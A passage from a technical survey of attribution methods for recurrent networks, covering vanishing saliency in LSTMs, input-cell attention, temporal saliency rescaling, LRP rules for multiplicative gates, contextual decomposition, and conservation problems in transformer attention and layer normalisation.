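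### One output gate too many

The simplified formula of Ismail and colleagues also exaggerates the fading. They multiply together one derivative per step,

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot \big(1-\tanh^2(c_t)\big) \odot f_t$$

which applies the output gate and the slope of tanh at every step, whereas the cell-state route passes through them once, at the end. The mistake is to treat a change in $c_{t-1}$ as an equal change in $h_{t-1}$. Since $h_{t-1} = o_{t-1} \odot \tanh(c_{t-1})$, converting one into the other requires dividing by $o_{t-1} \odot (1-\tanh^2(c_{t-1}))$, and that cancels the extra factor from the step before. In the full product only the factor at step $T$ remains.

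Their formula gives much smaller gradients than the correct one. With a forget gate of 0.99, an output gate of 0.5 and a cell state of 0.5, it multiplies the gradient by about 0.39 per step, which leaves less than a ten-thousandth after ten steps. The correct cell-state product leaves 0.90 after the same ten steps, and applying the output factor once reduces this to 0.36. Under their formula, almost any LSTM would appear insensitive to inputs more than a dozen steps back. Early gradients can still vanish under the correct formula, but how far back a saliency map is usable depends on the forget gates, which anyone with access to the network can read.

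### A box in the noise

For their main experiment, Ismail and colleagues built samples whose informative part they knew. Each sample has 100 features over 100 time steps, filled with random noise. Inside a box covering some features and some steps, they added 1 to every value for the positive class and subtracted 1 for the negative class. They then trained an LSTM to tell the classes apart and compared its gradient saliency $R$ with the sample, using a weighted Jaccard score:

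$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is meant to be better. The table includes their modified LSTM, which uses input-cell attention.

| Position of the box | LSTM accuracy | LSTM score | Modified LSTM accuracy | Modified LSTM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (steps 0–30) | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Middle (steps 30–70) | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
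| Late (steps 70–100) | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The early box is weak evidence of vanishing saliency, even though it looks like the clearest case. The LSTM's accuracy was 53.4%, barely better than guessing, so it never learned to use the box, and a map that leaves the box blank may be correct. The same is true of most of the other failures. Across six datasets, the LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM (which also reads the sequence backwards) scored 0.000 ten times, and in nine of those cases the accuracy was between 49% and 54%.

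The tenth result, for the LSTM with the middle box, is the important one. The network classified 98.6% of samples correctly, which it could only do by using the box, yet its saliency map scored 0.000. On a second measure, distance from an ideal map, it scored 1.003, while a blank map would score 1.

The Jaccard score can also mislead. If every saliency value is smaller than the input value it is compared with, $J$ reduces to $\sum_i R_i / \sum_i |x_i|$, which depends only on the map's overall strength and not on where the highlights are. That may be why the LSTM reached only 0.019 with the box at the end. Another variant takes the maximum of each hidden feature over all steps, which gives the gradient a short path back to early inputs. It had at least 99.9% accuracy for all three positions but never scored above 0.002, so a low score alone doesn't prove that the gradient faded over time.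 It is safer to compare scores for the same plain LSTM, which drop by a factor of more than 35 when the box moves from the end to the middle.

### Remembering without a gradient

A network can use an input to which its output has almost no gradient. The simplest example has a single hidden unit:

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

If the unit starts at $h_0 = 0$ and receives $+1$ as its first input and 0 at every later step, its state climbs to about 0.96 and stays there. If the first input is $-1$, the state settles at about $-0.96$. The state therefore keeps the sign of the first input indefinitely. But near 0.96 the derivative from one step to the next is only about 0.17, so after ten steps the gradient of the state with respect to the first input is about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Changing that input from 1 to 1.01 has almost no effect on the state by then, even though changing it to $-1$ would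 reverse the state's sign.

*Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) describes this combination of robust memory and vanishing gradient for any system that stores information in a set of stable states. An earlier paper, *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), notes that a vanishing gradient can mean the state is settling towards a point that it would have reached from anywhere nearby. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) treats retaining information and retaining a gradient as related but distinct. In an LSTM, the hidden-state route can retain information while the gradient vanishes, because the gates can keep rewriting the same content into memory. The LSTM with the middle box may have retained its information this way, or it may have managed with a weak trace, because the box repeats the same signal over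 many cells.

Integrated gradients can in principle recover such an input. With a baseline of $-1$ for the first input in the example, the attributions must add up to the full change in the state, about 1.9. But the path has length 2, and nearly all of that change happens in an interval about 0.002 wide around $x_1 = 0$, where the gradient reaches about 1,000. An approximation with 50 steps can miss this interval or greatly overestimate the change, though the completeness check detects either error.

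### Input-cell attention

The modification that Ismail and colleagues propose gives the LSTM direct access to earlier inputs. At each step $t$ it works as follows:

1. Collect all inputs so far, $x_1, \dots, x_t$, as the rows of a matrix $X_t$ with $t$ rows and $N$ columns, one per feature.
2. Compute attention weights $A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^{\top})\big)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned. $A_t$ has $r$ rows, and each row contains one weight per time step, adding up to 1.
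3. Form $M_t = A_t X_t$. Each of its $r$ rows is a weighted average of the inputs so far.
4. Average these rows into one vector of length $N$, as in the main experiments, or join them end to end.
5. Feed the result to the LSTM in place of $x_t$, and leave the rest of the LSTM equations as they were.

The gradient can now flow from the score to $h_T$, then to $M_T$, and directly to any $x_s$, without passing through any forget gates. With equal weights over 100 steps, this route multiplies every input's gradient by 0.01, so the factor no longer favours late inputs. For the first input, 0.01 is larger than the factor of 0.006 left by a forget gate of 0.95 over the same steps.

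In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), the first reviewer objected that the method only adds attention over the inputs. The LSTM's gradient still vanishes, so the paper changes the model without solving the problem in its title. Another reviewer called the new model "accumulative rather than sequential", and a third wondered whether attention alone would do as well without the LSTM, which the paper doesn't test.

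The box task strengthens the reviewers' objection. At the last step, an LSTM with equal attention weights would receive the average of each feature over time. A box covering 30 of 100 steps shifts that average up or down by 0.3, while the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The LSTM could therefore separate the classes from the final input alone, without memory. That would explain why accuracy with the early box rose from 53.4% to 100%. The modified model's map may explain that model well, but it doesn't show what the original LSTM did.

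Ismail and colleagues replied with a test in which only the last ten steps used attention. Saliency lasted longer than in a plain LSTM but still faded, which they took as proof that attention at the end didn't cause the improvement. The first reviewer remained unconvinced. They found the set-up unclear and suggested that the LSTM had been disrupted when its inputs suddenly changed from raw values to averages. The doubt is reasonable, because if those ten steps could attend to the whole sequence, they had a direct route to every input, and the fading needs some other explanation.

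Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, kept the architecture but changed how the network is trained. They repeatedly masked the inputs with the smallest gradients and penalised the network if its output changed. This increased the time per epoch on an image dataset from 24 seconds to about 75. When they repeated the box test, the LSTM's bias towards late steps disappeared. The results were much weaker on a wider set of ten synthetic datasets, where the precision of the LSTM's gradient maps, measured against a random ranking, went from −0.113 to −0.119. With integrated gradients it improved from −0.083 to −0.024, still below random. The method also produces a different network, so it can't be used to explain one that is already deployed.

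### Brain scans and short sentences

A test on brain scans in the 2019 paper by Ismail and colleagues provides the best evidence that a standard LSTM's saliency map can miss inputs the LSTM uses. The scans recorded activity in 360 brain regions. The classifier had to tell whether a person was playing a gambling game or doing a memory task, using 38 time steps of task activity followed by 10 steps of rest. Classifiers trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so the rest period contains nothing useful for telling the tasks apart.

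More than 70% of the values that the LSTM's map ranked in the top 10% came from the rest period, which makes up only 21% of the steps. Removing the top 10% lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the top 10% found with the input-cell attention model lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%. (The attention model lost 9.5% when its own top values were removed.) So the LSTM relied on measurements that its own gradient map didn't rank in the top 10%, and this comparison doesn't depend on the Jaccard score. It lacks a control that removes randomly chosen values from the task period, so some of the gap between 2% and 6% may come simply from avoiding the rest period.

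Results on sentences look more favourable. In "I hate the movie that I saw last night", Li and colleagues found that "hate" still stood out seven or eight steps later in a simple recurrent network and two kinds of LSTM. They concluded that none of the models had vanishing gradients on this sentence. This doesn't contradict the other experiments, because even a forget gate of 0.90 leaves 0.43 of the gradient after eight steps. Ismail and colleagues already saw steady fading over 28 steps when they fed an LSTM images of handwritten digits one row at a time.

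Distance from the output doesn't fully explain low saliency, as another of Li and colleagues' sentences shows. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simple recurrent network's saliency map highlighted only the second clause, yet the network classified the sentence as very negative. When they ran "though the plot is interesting" by itself, which takes one extra forward pass, the same network classified it as positive with high confidence. The first clause must have determined the negative classification, although its saliency was low and it ended only a few words before the output.

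### Temporal saliency rescaling

Temporal saliency rescaling (TSR) works on a trained network and leaves it unchanged. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, developed it after finding that saliency methods usually picked out the right time steps but then highlighted nearly every feature within them. TSR scores steps and features separately, on top of any existing method:

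1. Compute the ordinary map $R(X)$.
2. For each time step $t$, set all its features to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over the whole map. The total is the time score $\Delta_t$.
3. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, blank one feature at a time and add up the changes in the map in the same way. This gives the feature score $\Delta_i$.
4. Multiply the two: $R^{\mathrm{TSR}}_{i,t} = \Delta_i \times \Delta_t$.

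The published algorithm describes step 3 as masking feature $i$ at time $t$, but its formula masks the feature at every time step, so users should check which version their code implements. Because TSR measures changes anywhere in the saliency map, an early input with a faded gradient can still get a high score if masking it changes the gradients of later inputs.

TSR takes considerable computation. It computes about $T + T(1-\alpha)N$ maps, where $T$ is the number of time steps, $N$ is the number of features, and $\alpha$ here is the share of time steps skipped in step 3. For ten seconds of speech with 1,000 time steps and 80 frequency bands, skipping 90% of the time steps still leaves 9,000 maps. A faster variant scores each time step and each feature once over the whole recording, which takes only $T + N$ maps, or 1,080 in this example. Text needs only one score per token, so the time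 scores are enough, and they take one map per token.

The benchmark avoids the main flaw of the earlier box experiment, as it reports only models with more than 95% accuracy. It has ten layouts of informative values, each combined with seven kinds of background signal. These are the results for gradient saliency with and without TSR on two layouts, where higher is better:

| Measure | Middle box, gradient | Middle box, with TSR | Moving box, gradient | Moving box, with TSR |
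|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (area under curve) | 0.328 | 0.381 | 0.229 | 0.326 |
| Recall (area under curve) | 0.457 | 0.471 | 0.394 | 0.456 |

All of these figures come from a temporal convolutional network, which slides filters along the time axis and has no hidden state that could fade. For LSTMs, Ismail and colleagues found that removing inputs in order of saliency lowered accuracy no faster than removing them at random. Their example maps look better with TSR across several architectures, which is encouraging, but the evidence that TSR fixes an LSTM's map is mostly visual.

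### Later work on time series

Researchers have since proposed many methods for time series, including *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), which uses an information bottleneck and includes a test on an LSTM. Most of them learn a mask over the input. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that the usual deletion test has favoured these methods unfairly. It removes many values at once, so a value that raised the prediction and another that lowered it can cancel out, even if a map ranked both correctly. They remove values one at a time instead and add up every change along the way:

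$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\| F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \big\|_1$$

Here $F$ gives the class probabilities and $x_k$ is the input without its $k$ highest-ranked values. They used a GRU, a gated recurrent network similar to an LSTM, to predict which hospital patients would die. With $K = 50$, plain integrated gradients scored 0.342, the best mask-based method scored 0.204, and their own method, TIMING, scored 0.366. TIMING computes integrated gradients while keeping random stretches of the input at their real values. This makes the points on the path look less artificial, but the attributions no longer add up to the change in output.

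Part of that lead may come from the test replacing removed values with zero, the same baseline that TIMING and integrated gradients use. In a second comparison on the same patients, with 10% of the values removed, TIMING scored 0.597 and integrated gradients 0.549 when the replacement was zero. When the replacement was the average value, they scored 0.250 and 0.243. On synthetic data where the informative values were known, some mask-based methods found far more of them than integrated gradients did, with one reaching a recall of 0.851 compared with 0.433. As with the early box, though, nobody knows whether the network used all of those values. TSR wasn't among the 13 methods compared, and the averages don't separate early inputs from late ones, so the results don't show whether integrated gradients fades in a GRU.

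For its test, *TimeSliver* (2026) ranks the time points, keeps only some of them, and trains new models on those. This measures whether the kept points contain enough information for the task, but not whether the original model used them. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) criticises TSR and its successors for still producing a flat map that scores each cell separately.

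Standard methods remain in use on LSTMs despite these problems. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) applies integrated gradients and SHAP to an LSTM that diagnoses faults in a simulated chemical plant. SHAP averages each input's effect over many combinations of the others. The paper averages each sensor's scores over multiple input sequences to find the sensors that matter most. An engineer who wants to know when a fault began to show would also have to check whether the scores for early time steps had faded.

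### Telling an unused input from a faded gradient

A few checks can usually show why a stretch of the input has almost no saliency. They require access to the network but no retraining.

1. **Check the accuracy.** Measure it on examples where the answer depends on early inputs. If it's near chance, as with the early box, the network probably never learned to use them.
2. **Plot the gradient against distance.** Average the size of the gradient over many examples for each distance from the output. A steady decline by the same ratio per step, whatever the inputs contain, points to fading. If 0.006 is left after 100 steps, for instance, the network behaves as if its forget gate were 0.95.
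3. **Replace the whole stretch.** Use real material from other examples, try several replacements, and record the change in the score. Replacing single values is too weak a test. In Jang and colleagues' comparison, occluding one value at a time reached a CPD of only 0.016.
4. **Run the rest alone.** This is Li and colleagues' test with the second clause. Also run the blank stretch alone, in case another passage repeats its meaning.
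5. **Multiply the forget gates.** Do this for each entry of the cell state, from the end of the stretch to the output, and look at the largest products.

Steps 3 to 5 together narrow down the explanation:

| Largest gate products | Output when the stretch changes | Likely reason for the blank map |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Changes | The gradient faded, but the network kept the information by rewriting it |
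| Near zero | Stays the same | The network forgot the stretch, and the map is right |
| Well above zero | Changes | A gate or the output has levelled off, so the gradient is small for another reason |
| Well above zero | Stays the same | The output doesn't depend on the stretch, or other inputs repeat its content |

If the output changes, gradient saliency is the wrong method for that input. Occluding whole words or stretches is the simplest replacement. Integrated gradients can also work if the sum of its attributions passes the completeness check, and LRP avoids gate derivatives.

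## Relevance propagation through LSTM gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids gate derivatives, but Bach and colleagues wrote its rules for layers that sum weighted inputs, and an LSTM also multiplies gate values by other activations. Applying LRP to an LSTM therefore requires a rule for dividing relevance between the two factors of each product, and a poor choice makes the relevance map close to random.

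### From sums to products

Papers on LRP call the amount a unit receives its relevance, written $R$. A linear layer computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, and work on LSTMs mostly uses the ε-rule, by which unit $i$ receives from unit $j$

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

The stabiliser $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero. Each unit adds up the relevance it receives from all the units it fed. Suppose two inputs supply 3 and −1 and the bias supplies 0.5, so the output is 2.5. If the output's relevance is also 2.5, the inputs receive 3 and −1, and the remaining 0.5 stays with the bias. At an activation function such as tanh, LRP passes the relevance through unchanged.

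These rules cover most of an LSTM, including the sum in $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$, where each term receives relevance in proportion to its value. But each term is the product of a gate and a signal, and the ε-rule can only divide relevance among the terms of a sum.

If a forget gate is 0.8 and the old cell value is 2, the output is 1.6. The derivative with respect to the gate is 2, so gradient × input assigns the gate 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The derivative with respect to the old cell value is 0.8, so that value also gets 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The total is 3.2, twice the output, which breaks conservation. The excess grows with longer products. After a value passes through ten forget gates, the result is a product of eleven factors, each of which would get the full amount.

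Researchers have tried four rules that do conserve the total relevance. The table shows the gate's share under each rule, followed by the signal's share, for the same gate and two different signals.

| Rule | Signal 2, output 1.6 | Signal −0.7, output −0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0 and 1.6 | 0 and −0.56 |
| Equal split | 0.8 and 0.8 | −0.28 and −0.28 |
| Proportional to value | 0.46 and 1.14 | −4.48 and 3.92 |
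| Proportional to absolute value | 0.46 and 1.14 | −0.30 and −0.26 |

The proportional rule divides by the sum of gate and signal. In the right-hand column that sum is only 0.1, so both shares become far larger than the output, and the negative signal gets a positive score.

### The case for the signal and the case for an equal split

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) introduced the rule that gives all the relevance to the signal. They argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, where it controls how much of the signal gets through. With a signal of 2, lowering the gate from 0.8 to 0.4 would reduce the product from 1.6 to 0.8, and the product would then receive less relevance from the layer above.

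Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) add a more formal argument in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*. They find the nearest point where the product of gate and signal is zero and credit each factor for its change from that point. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the nearest such point has the same gate value and a signal of zero, and the gate gets no credit. The argument is exact only if the signal has no tanh, because tanh's flattening leaves a remainder.

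The argument for an equal split is that removing either factor would make the product zero. DeltaTrace divides the products in attention on the same principle. However, the split depends on whether removing the gate means setting it to 0 or to 0.5, its value with no input and no bias. Suppose the gate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the signal from 0 to 2. If the gate rises first, it adds nothing and the signal then adds 1.6. If the signal rises first, it adds 1.0 and the gate then adds 0.6. Averaged over both orders, the gate gets 0.3 and the signal 1.3, so with this baseline the signal deserves most of the credit.

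The signal rule is also easy to program. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that it equals gradient × input with the gate held constant in the backward pass. The gate's derivative is then zero, and the signal gets 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. An LSTM's tanh functions need similar treatment, because gradient × input would otherwise multiply by their slope. If we write $\tanh(z)$ as $z$ times the ratio $\tanh(z)/z$ and hold that ratio constant, the relevance passes through unchanged.

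### A first test on film reviews

In 2017, Arras and colleagues tested the signal rule on a bidirectional LSTM that Li and colleagues had trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews. The model sorts sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 46.3% accuracy. Its accuracy is 82.9% when the only classes are positive and negative.

The deletion test used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and blanked up to five words in each. In sentences that the model had classified correctly, the test blanked the most relevant words first, which should lower accuracy. In misclassified sentences, it blanked the words with the lowest scores first, which should raise accuracy by removing evidence against the true class. LRP changed accuracy faster than the squared gradient in both cases. On the misclassified sentences, the squared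 gradient did worse than random deletion because it can't be negative, so its lowest scores mark irrelevant words such as "into" and "that".

The signs of the scores also fit the context. With "very negative" as the target, "n't" got a negative score before "waste" and a positive one before "worth". This was a fairly weak comparison, though, because the only other method tested can't give negative scores.

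### Arithmetic with known answers

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) later compared relevance propagation with stronger baselines and included a task with a known answer. Each step of the input is a pair of numbers, one of which is zero. At two random steps the nonzero number is in the first slot, and at every other step it is in the second. The LSTM has to output the sum of the two nonzero first-slot numbers or, in a separate task, the earlier one minus the later one. A faithful map should therefore score these two numbers according to their values, with the sign of the later one reversed for subtraction, and score every other step zero.

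Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs per task, each with a single memory cell, and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The table shows how the scores correlated with the numbers and what share of the total absolute score fell on the two positions that matter. Contextual decomposition, the third method in the table, splits the hidden state into a part due to a chosen phrase and a part due to everything else.

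| Method | Addition: earlier number | Addition: share | Subtraction: earlier number | Subtraction: later number | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 100% | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 | 100% | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |
| LRP, signal takes all | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| LRP, equal split | 0.29 | 54% | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% |
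| LRP, proportional | 0.01 | 18% | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% |
| LRP, absolute value | 0.07 | 18% | 0.01 | −0.23 | 15% |

On subtraction, both proportional rules put no more of the score on the two positions than an even spread over the sequence would, which is about 15%. Addition is easier because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. For subtraction, the LSTM has to track whether a number has already appeared, which it does with its gates. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails on subtraction because the training data had no sequences with only one relevant number. They think contextual decomposition fails because it approximates the gates poorly when they are nearly saturated.

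Gradient × input passes both tests even though it breaks conservation in the example above. It probably passes because these gates are often nearly saturated, so little of the gate's excess share reaches the input.

The signal rule's result is strong but narrow, because the correct answer on this task assigns relevance only to the values of the numbers and none to the information about order, which is what a gate would carry. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues also report that the rule does worse on this task when the LSTM has more memory cells, perhaps because the gates then help to store the numbers. This matters in practice because most LSTMs in real use have hundreds of cells.

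The same comparison included a second test on film reviews, which removed up to three words per sentence. Arras and colleagues scaled the change in accuracy so that random removal scores 0 and occlusion, measured by the drop in probability, scores 100.

| Method | Correct sentences, highest scores first | Misclassified sentences, lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
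| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |

Occlusion has an advantage here because it measures nearly the same thing as the test. The signal rule almost matches it on the correct sentences with far less computation. The results are also consistent with another group's work. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports that, in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018), LRP with the signal rule was among the best methods on a task where a verb has to agree with its subject.

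### What contextual decomposition adds

To see how the LSTM handles negation, Arras and colleagues built 213 two-word phrases that the model classified as negative, each a negation followed by a positive word. With "negative" as the target class, the negation scored 2.5 on average and the positive word −1.4. These scores show that the negation mattered, but not whether the LSTM treats a word like "never" as negative in itself or uses it to reverse the meaning of the next word.

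Contextual decomposition can separate these. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, choose a phrase and split the hidden state at every step into $h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$. The part $\beta_t$ comes from the phrase alone, and $\gamma_t$ contains everything that involves other words. The calculation runs forward through the sentence, and each step works as follows:

1. Write the input of each gate as a sum of parts from the phrase, the other words and the bias.
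2. Divide the gate's value among these parts. Each part gets the change it causes when added to the sum, averaged over the possible orders, with the bias always first.
3. Split the candidate $g_t$ in the same way and multiply out the products in the cell update. Terms that come from the phrase alone, or from the phrase and a bias, go to the phrase. All others go to the rest, including those that combine the phrase with another word.
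4. Split the tanh of the new cell state in the same way and multiply both parts by the output gate, which stays whole.

For two parts $y_1$ and $y_2$ inside a tanh, the first gets

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

At the end, the product of the output weights and $\beta_T$ is the phrase's score.

The forget gate from the earlier example shows what happens with negation. In "a great film this is not", suppose the cell value is 2 before the last word, and "not" closes the gate to 0.1. The new value is 0.2. If the gate has no bias, its starting value is 0.5 and "not" contributes −0.4. If the phrase is "a great film this is", it gets 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and the rest gets −0.4 × 2 = −0.8. If the phrase is "not", it gets nothing from this product, because the −0.8 involves both "not" and the earlier words. If the phrase is the whole sentence, it gets 0.2.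 Subtracting the scores of the parts from the score of the whole gives 0.2 − 1.0 − 0 = −0.8, the effect of the negation.

A method that scores only single words can't measure what the words in a phrase contribute in combination. It scores a phrase by adding up the scores of its words, so subtracting those word scores from the phrase score always leaves zero.

Murdoch and colleagues computed this interaction for negated phrases in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". Their LSTM classified reviews as positive or negative with 87.2% accuracy. The interactions for phrases that negation made positive were clearly separate from the interactions for phrases it made negative. Occlusion can also score whole phrases, but its scores for the two groups overlapped around zero.

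In a restaurant or shop review containing "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while four other methods scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. Murdoch and colleagues also looked for film reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole review, and measured on a scale from 0 to 1 how well each method separated positive phrases from negative ones. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, gradient × input 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33.

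These tests compare the scores with human labels, so they mainly measure plausibility. The LSTM may have used "favorite" as part of a negative expression, so a negative score in context could also be right. Murdoch and colleagues also checked single-word scores against the weights of a linear model, but Arras and colleagues object that such a model ignores word order, which the LSTM can use. The split is an approximation, as *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out, and the poor result on subtraction shows that it can be very inaccurate. Computing it also takes one pass through the network per phrase.

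### When the gate makes the decision

For the same sentence, the signal rule instead gives the remaining 0.2 to "a great film this is" and nothing to "not", although "not" removed nine tenths of the cell's value. The gate's effect does appear in the result, as the rule's defenders say, but only as a low score for the other words, so the map looks the same as it would for a weakly positive phrase with no negation.

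Arras and colleagues found such a case themselves. They trained an LSTM to predict the final reward from the record of a simple game, in which an agent moves left or right to collect coins that count only after it has picked up a moneybag. The network stored the moneybag in memory and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. In their example games, the signal rule gave credit to the coins but none to the moneybag, while the equal split and the proportional rule both gave the moneybag credit. However, this LSTM used a sigmoid instead of tanh for its signal, which removes the formal argument for the signal rule, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a standard LSTM.

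Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, also set the weights of several standard LSTMs by hand so that their workings were known. One network detects whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" followed at some point by a "b". On "acb", LRP with the signal rule credited only the "b". The "a" adds nothing to the counter that determines the score, but the "b" counts only if an "a" comes before it.

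A deletion test on this network measured how much of a string had to be deleted before no pair remained. LRP needed 64.3%, occlusion 61.8% and integrated gradients 47.5%, compared with 96.1% for random deletion and 42.7% for the best possible order, so LRP's maps were still useful. On a second network for the same task, which overwrites its memory at every step, LRP assigned relevance only to the last letter and did no better than chance (96.0%), while occlusion needed 52.6%. LRP did best on a third network, which had to find the bracket that needed closing. The gradient methods gave blank maps because this network was saturated, but LRP highlighted the right bracket.

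Defenders of the signal rule make two further arguments. First, a word usually affects the signal as well as the gates, so it can get credit through the signal. The average score of 2.5 for negations supports this, although Arras and colleagues had kept only negations that the model recognised reliably. Second, the alternatives do worse on trained LSTMs with standard gates, as the arithmetic and sentiment results show. That is a good reason to use the signal rule by default, but a score of zero still doesn't show that a word is irrelevant. The simplest way to check is to occlude the word.

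Another option is to change the LSTM. *RUDDER* (2018), a method for crediting delayed rewards to earlier actions, fixes the forget gate at 1 and feeds the other gates only the outputs of memory cells, so inputs enter the memory only through the signal. But the LSTM in the moneybag game was built in a similar way, and the moneybag still acted through a gate, by way of another cell. The redesign therefore works better with a rule that sends some relevance through the gates. It also can't be used to explain a network that is already trained.

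### Missing relevance

A large gap between the output score and the sum of the input relevances is the easiest sign of trouble to detect. The missing relevance is usually in the biases or the stabiliser. In the linear example, the bias absorbed 0.5 out of 2.5. An LSTM has biases in every gate and candidate at every time step, though under the signal rule only those on the signal's path receive relevance. With rules that send relevance through the gates, Arras and colleagues found that some relevance also remained at the input gate of the first time step.

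Conserving the total relevance doesn't make the map more accurate. In 2017, Arras and colleagues tried a version that conserves the total by spreading the relevance assigned to the biases and the stabiliser evenly over each layer's inputs, but it did slightly worse in the deletion test. The proportional rule also conserves the total at each product, but its maps were close to random.

The stabiliser absorbs the most relevance when large contributions cancel. If two inputs contribute 0.500 and −0.499, their sum is 0.001. Without a stabiliser, they would receive 500 and −499 times the output's relevance. With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.001, they receive 250 and −249.5 times, and half of the relevance disappears. A larger stabiliser reduces these multiples further but loses more relevance. The proportional rule needed an $\epsilon$ of 0.2 on the film reviews, where 0.001 was enough for the other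 LRP rules.

In an LSTM, LRP's stabiliser $\epsilon$ can blank out the whole beginning of a sequence. One of Hao's networks adds to its memory for each "a" and subtracts for each "b", so after an equal number of both, the cell state is almost zero. LRP sends that cell a tiny amount of relevance. Dividing by the cell value would restore the right scale for the preceding letters, but when that value is far below $\epsilon$, the stabiliser dominates the denominator and almost no relevance reaches them. Hao tested 1,000 strings that each began with such a balanced stretch. As the gates moved closer to 1 and the cell state closer to zero, the proportion of strings with a blank stretch rose from 0.2% to 99.8%, while the network's accuracy rose from 90.1% to 100%.

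If the stabiliser $\epsilon$ causes the blank stretch in the map, recomputing the map with a smaller $\epsilon$ should fill it in. If the stretch stays blank, the forget gates may be the cause, since their product shrinks the relevance of early timesteps just as it shrinks the gradient along the cell-state route.

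## Relevance propagation in transformers and state-space models

Like LSTMs, transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by a weight computed from the tokens, and layer normalisation divides each vector by its own standard deviation. Mamba computes the coefficients of its recurrence from the input. Each of these operations raises the same problem as an LSTM gate, and the most common fix, taken from the signal rule, is to hold one factor constant in the backward pass.

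### Two operations that break the total

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, treated gradient × input as a form of LRP and checked whether each part of a transformer conserves relevance under it. Seen this way, an operation with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$ passes relevance back as

$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\cdot\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

They found that layer normalisation and attention both change the total. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, with a small constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. The first formula below is the operation and the second is what happens to the relevance:

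$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}}, \qquad \sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

Since $\epsilon$ is usually tiny compared with the variance, the bracket is close to zero and almost all of the total disappears. The sum of gradient × input measures how the output responds when every entry grows by the same proportion. Making every entry 1% larger also makes the standard deviation 1% larger, so the output barely changes.

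Normalising the vector (4, 2, 0) changes its first entry to 1.22. For that output, gradient × input gives the three original entries scores of 0.41, −0.41 and 0, which add up to zero. Treating the standard deviation as a constant changes the scores to 1.63, −0.41 and 0, which add up to 1.22.

In attention, the relevance scores from gradient × input usually don't sum to the output, because the attention weights depend on the same tokens they multiply. Suppose an attention head takes two tokens, represented by the numbers 2 and −1, and gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The output is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. Suppose also that each match score, the number that goes into the softmax, is the token's number times a query value of 0.46. Gradient × input then assigns 2.04 to the first token, 0.02 to the second and 0.67 to the query. These scores sum to 2.73, nearly twice the output.

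Ali and colleagues hold both troublesome factors constant. Attention then becomes a linear layer with the attention weights $p_{ij}$ as its weights, and the usual LRP rule applies:

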